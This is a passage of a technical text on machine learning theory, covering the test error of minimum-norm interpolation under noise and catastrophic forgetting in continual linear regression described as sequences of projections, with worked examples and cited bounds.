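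If the true coefficients are normally distributed and all inputs have the same variance, the squared Euclidean norm is the optimal potential. Gradient descent from zero then finds the best perfect fit that minimising a potential can produce. With n data points, p parameters and noise of standard deviation s, its average squared error on new labels is

s²/(1 − n/p) + (1 − n/p).

The first term comes from noise, and the second from the part of the true parameters that the data do not determine.

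| n/p | No noise | s = 0.3 | s = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.49 |

For s = 0.7 and n/p = 0.9, the nearest perfect fit has more than three times the error of a model that always predicts zero. No other potential of this type would give a lower error, so the high error comes from fitting the noisy labels perfectly.

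If the inputs have different variances, the best potential depends on the noise. Varma and Hassibi's formula weights the square of each coefficient by v/(s²/(1 − n/p) + v), where v is the variance of its input. For s = 0.7 and n/p = 0.5, a coefficient whose input has variance 4 gets almost nine times the weight of one whose input has variance 0.1. The fit then puts more of the noise into the coefficients that have little effect on predictions. Without noise, all the weights are equal and the Euclidean norm is optimal again.

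No such formula exists for deep networks, but experiments also show that the nearest solution need not predict best. In the ResNet-18 runs of Azizan and colleagues, the ℓ₁₀ version of mirror descent was consistently more accurate than SGD on new CIFAR-10 images, and the ℓ₁ version was consistently the least accurate. From the starting point whose distances are given above, the ℓ₁₀ endpoint was about 3.5 times as far away as the SGD endpoint in Euclidean distance, and the ℓ₁ endpoint was 2.4 times as far. On MNIST, all four versions reached an accuracy of about 99% or more. Varma and Hassibi report that the potentials ranked differently in later tests on other models and datasets, so the advantage of ℓ₁₀ may be specific to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

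### Training that starts from earlier weights

Staying close to the start helps more when the start already contains useful information. Suppose a linear model has learned parameters b₁ on an earlier problem, and the new problem has true parameters b₂. With p parameters, n random normal inputs of variance 1 and no noise, gradient descent from b₁ has an average squared prediction error of (1 − n/p)‖b₂ − b₁‖². Starting from zero, the error would be (1 − n/p)‖b₂‖². If the distance between b₁ and b₂ is 10% of the length of b₂, starting from b₁ makes the error 100 times smaller.

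The drawback is that the model can forget the earlier problem. If a linear model trains to zero loss on one task after another, training on each task moves the parameters to the nearest point in that task's solution set. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, credit Evron and colleagues (2022) with this description. It describes forgetting exactly, because a sequence of tasks becomes a sequence of projections. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) builds on the fact that this is the block version of Kaczmarz's 1937 method, which solves linear equations by projecting onto the solutions of one group of equations at a time.

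Suppose the first task requires a = 1 and the second requires a + b = 2, so that only (1, 1) satisfies both. From (0, 0), training on the first task moves the parameters to (1, 0), and training on the second moves them to (1.5, 0.5), which makes the first task's prediction wrong by 0.5. Training on the first task again gives (1, 0.5), and returning to the second gives (1.25, 0.75). Each repetition halves the error on the first task.

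The amount forgotten depends on the angle φ between the two solution lines. If the parameters are a distance D from the joint solution after the first task, training on the second task leaves them ½D·sin(2φ) away from the first task's line. Nothing is forgotten when the lines coincide or are perpendicular, and forgetting is greatest at 45°, the angle in the example.

A projection never moves the parameters farther from any joint solution. If the tasks keep repeating, the parameters converge to the joint solution nearest their starting point, as they would if trained on all the data at once.

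After a single pass, how much the model forgets depends on the order of the tasks. Forgetting here is half the squared distance from the final parameters to each task's solution set, averaged over the tasks seen so far. Schliserman and Koren proved that if each of k tasks is an independent random draw, the expected forgetting is at most 10D₀²/k for any number of parameters, where D₀ is the distance from the start to a joint solution. Earlier guarantees for this kind of method shrank like k^(−1/4) and later k^(−3/4), until Dereziński and Dong reached 1/k in 2026. For 10,000 tasks, k^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/k is 0.0001.

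The proof compares the run with copies that each skip one task. Because the tasks are independent draws, a copy that has skipped a task has the same distribution as the original run one task earlier. After the skipped task, both go through the same projections, which cannot move them further apart. The parameters therefore change little from one late task to the next, and the final parameters fit the tasks about as well as the average parameters during the run.

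Random order is essential for this result. Suppose 101 tasks have solution lines in the plane that all pass through the joint solution, with each line turned by 0.9° from the one before, up to a total of 90°. Each projection onto the next line multiplies the distance from the joint solution by cos 0.9°, so a distance that starts at D is still 0.99D after the last task. Because the first and last lines are perpendicular, the final parameters are also 0.99D from the first task's line. The average forgetting is 0.24D², and the maximum for any sequence starting at distance D is 0.5D². If the tasks came in random order, the parameters would quickly converge to the joint solution and the model would forget almost nothing.

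*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* describes a benchmark in which each task uses a random subset of classes, and forgetting diminishes as more tasks arrive, even with ordinary SGD. According to the paper, such benchmarks may make it hard to tell whether a method for preventing forgetting works, since the random order already reduces forgetting. Real tasks often change gradually, as in the rotating example. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) studies orders that depend on how similar the tasks are. It uses the fact that learning a whole linear task amounts to one large gradient step on a modified loss.

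The projection description also holds for some classification problems, where the solution sets have flat faces and edges. For these problems, Schliserman and Koren's bound on forgetting has an extra factor of order log²k. In a nonlinear network, training on each task ends only near the projection. As long as J keeps full rank and each task moves the parameters a short distance d, the error per task is of order d², but these errors can add up over a long sequence of tasks.
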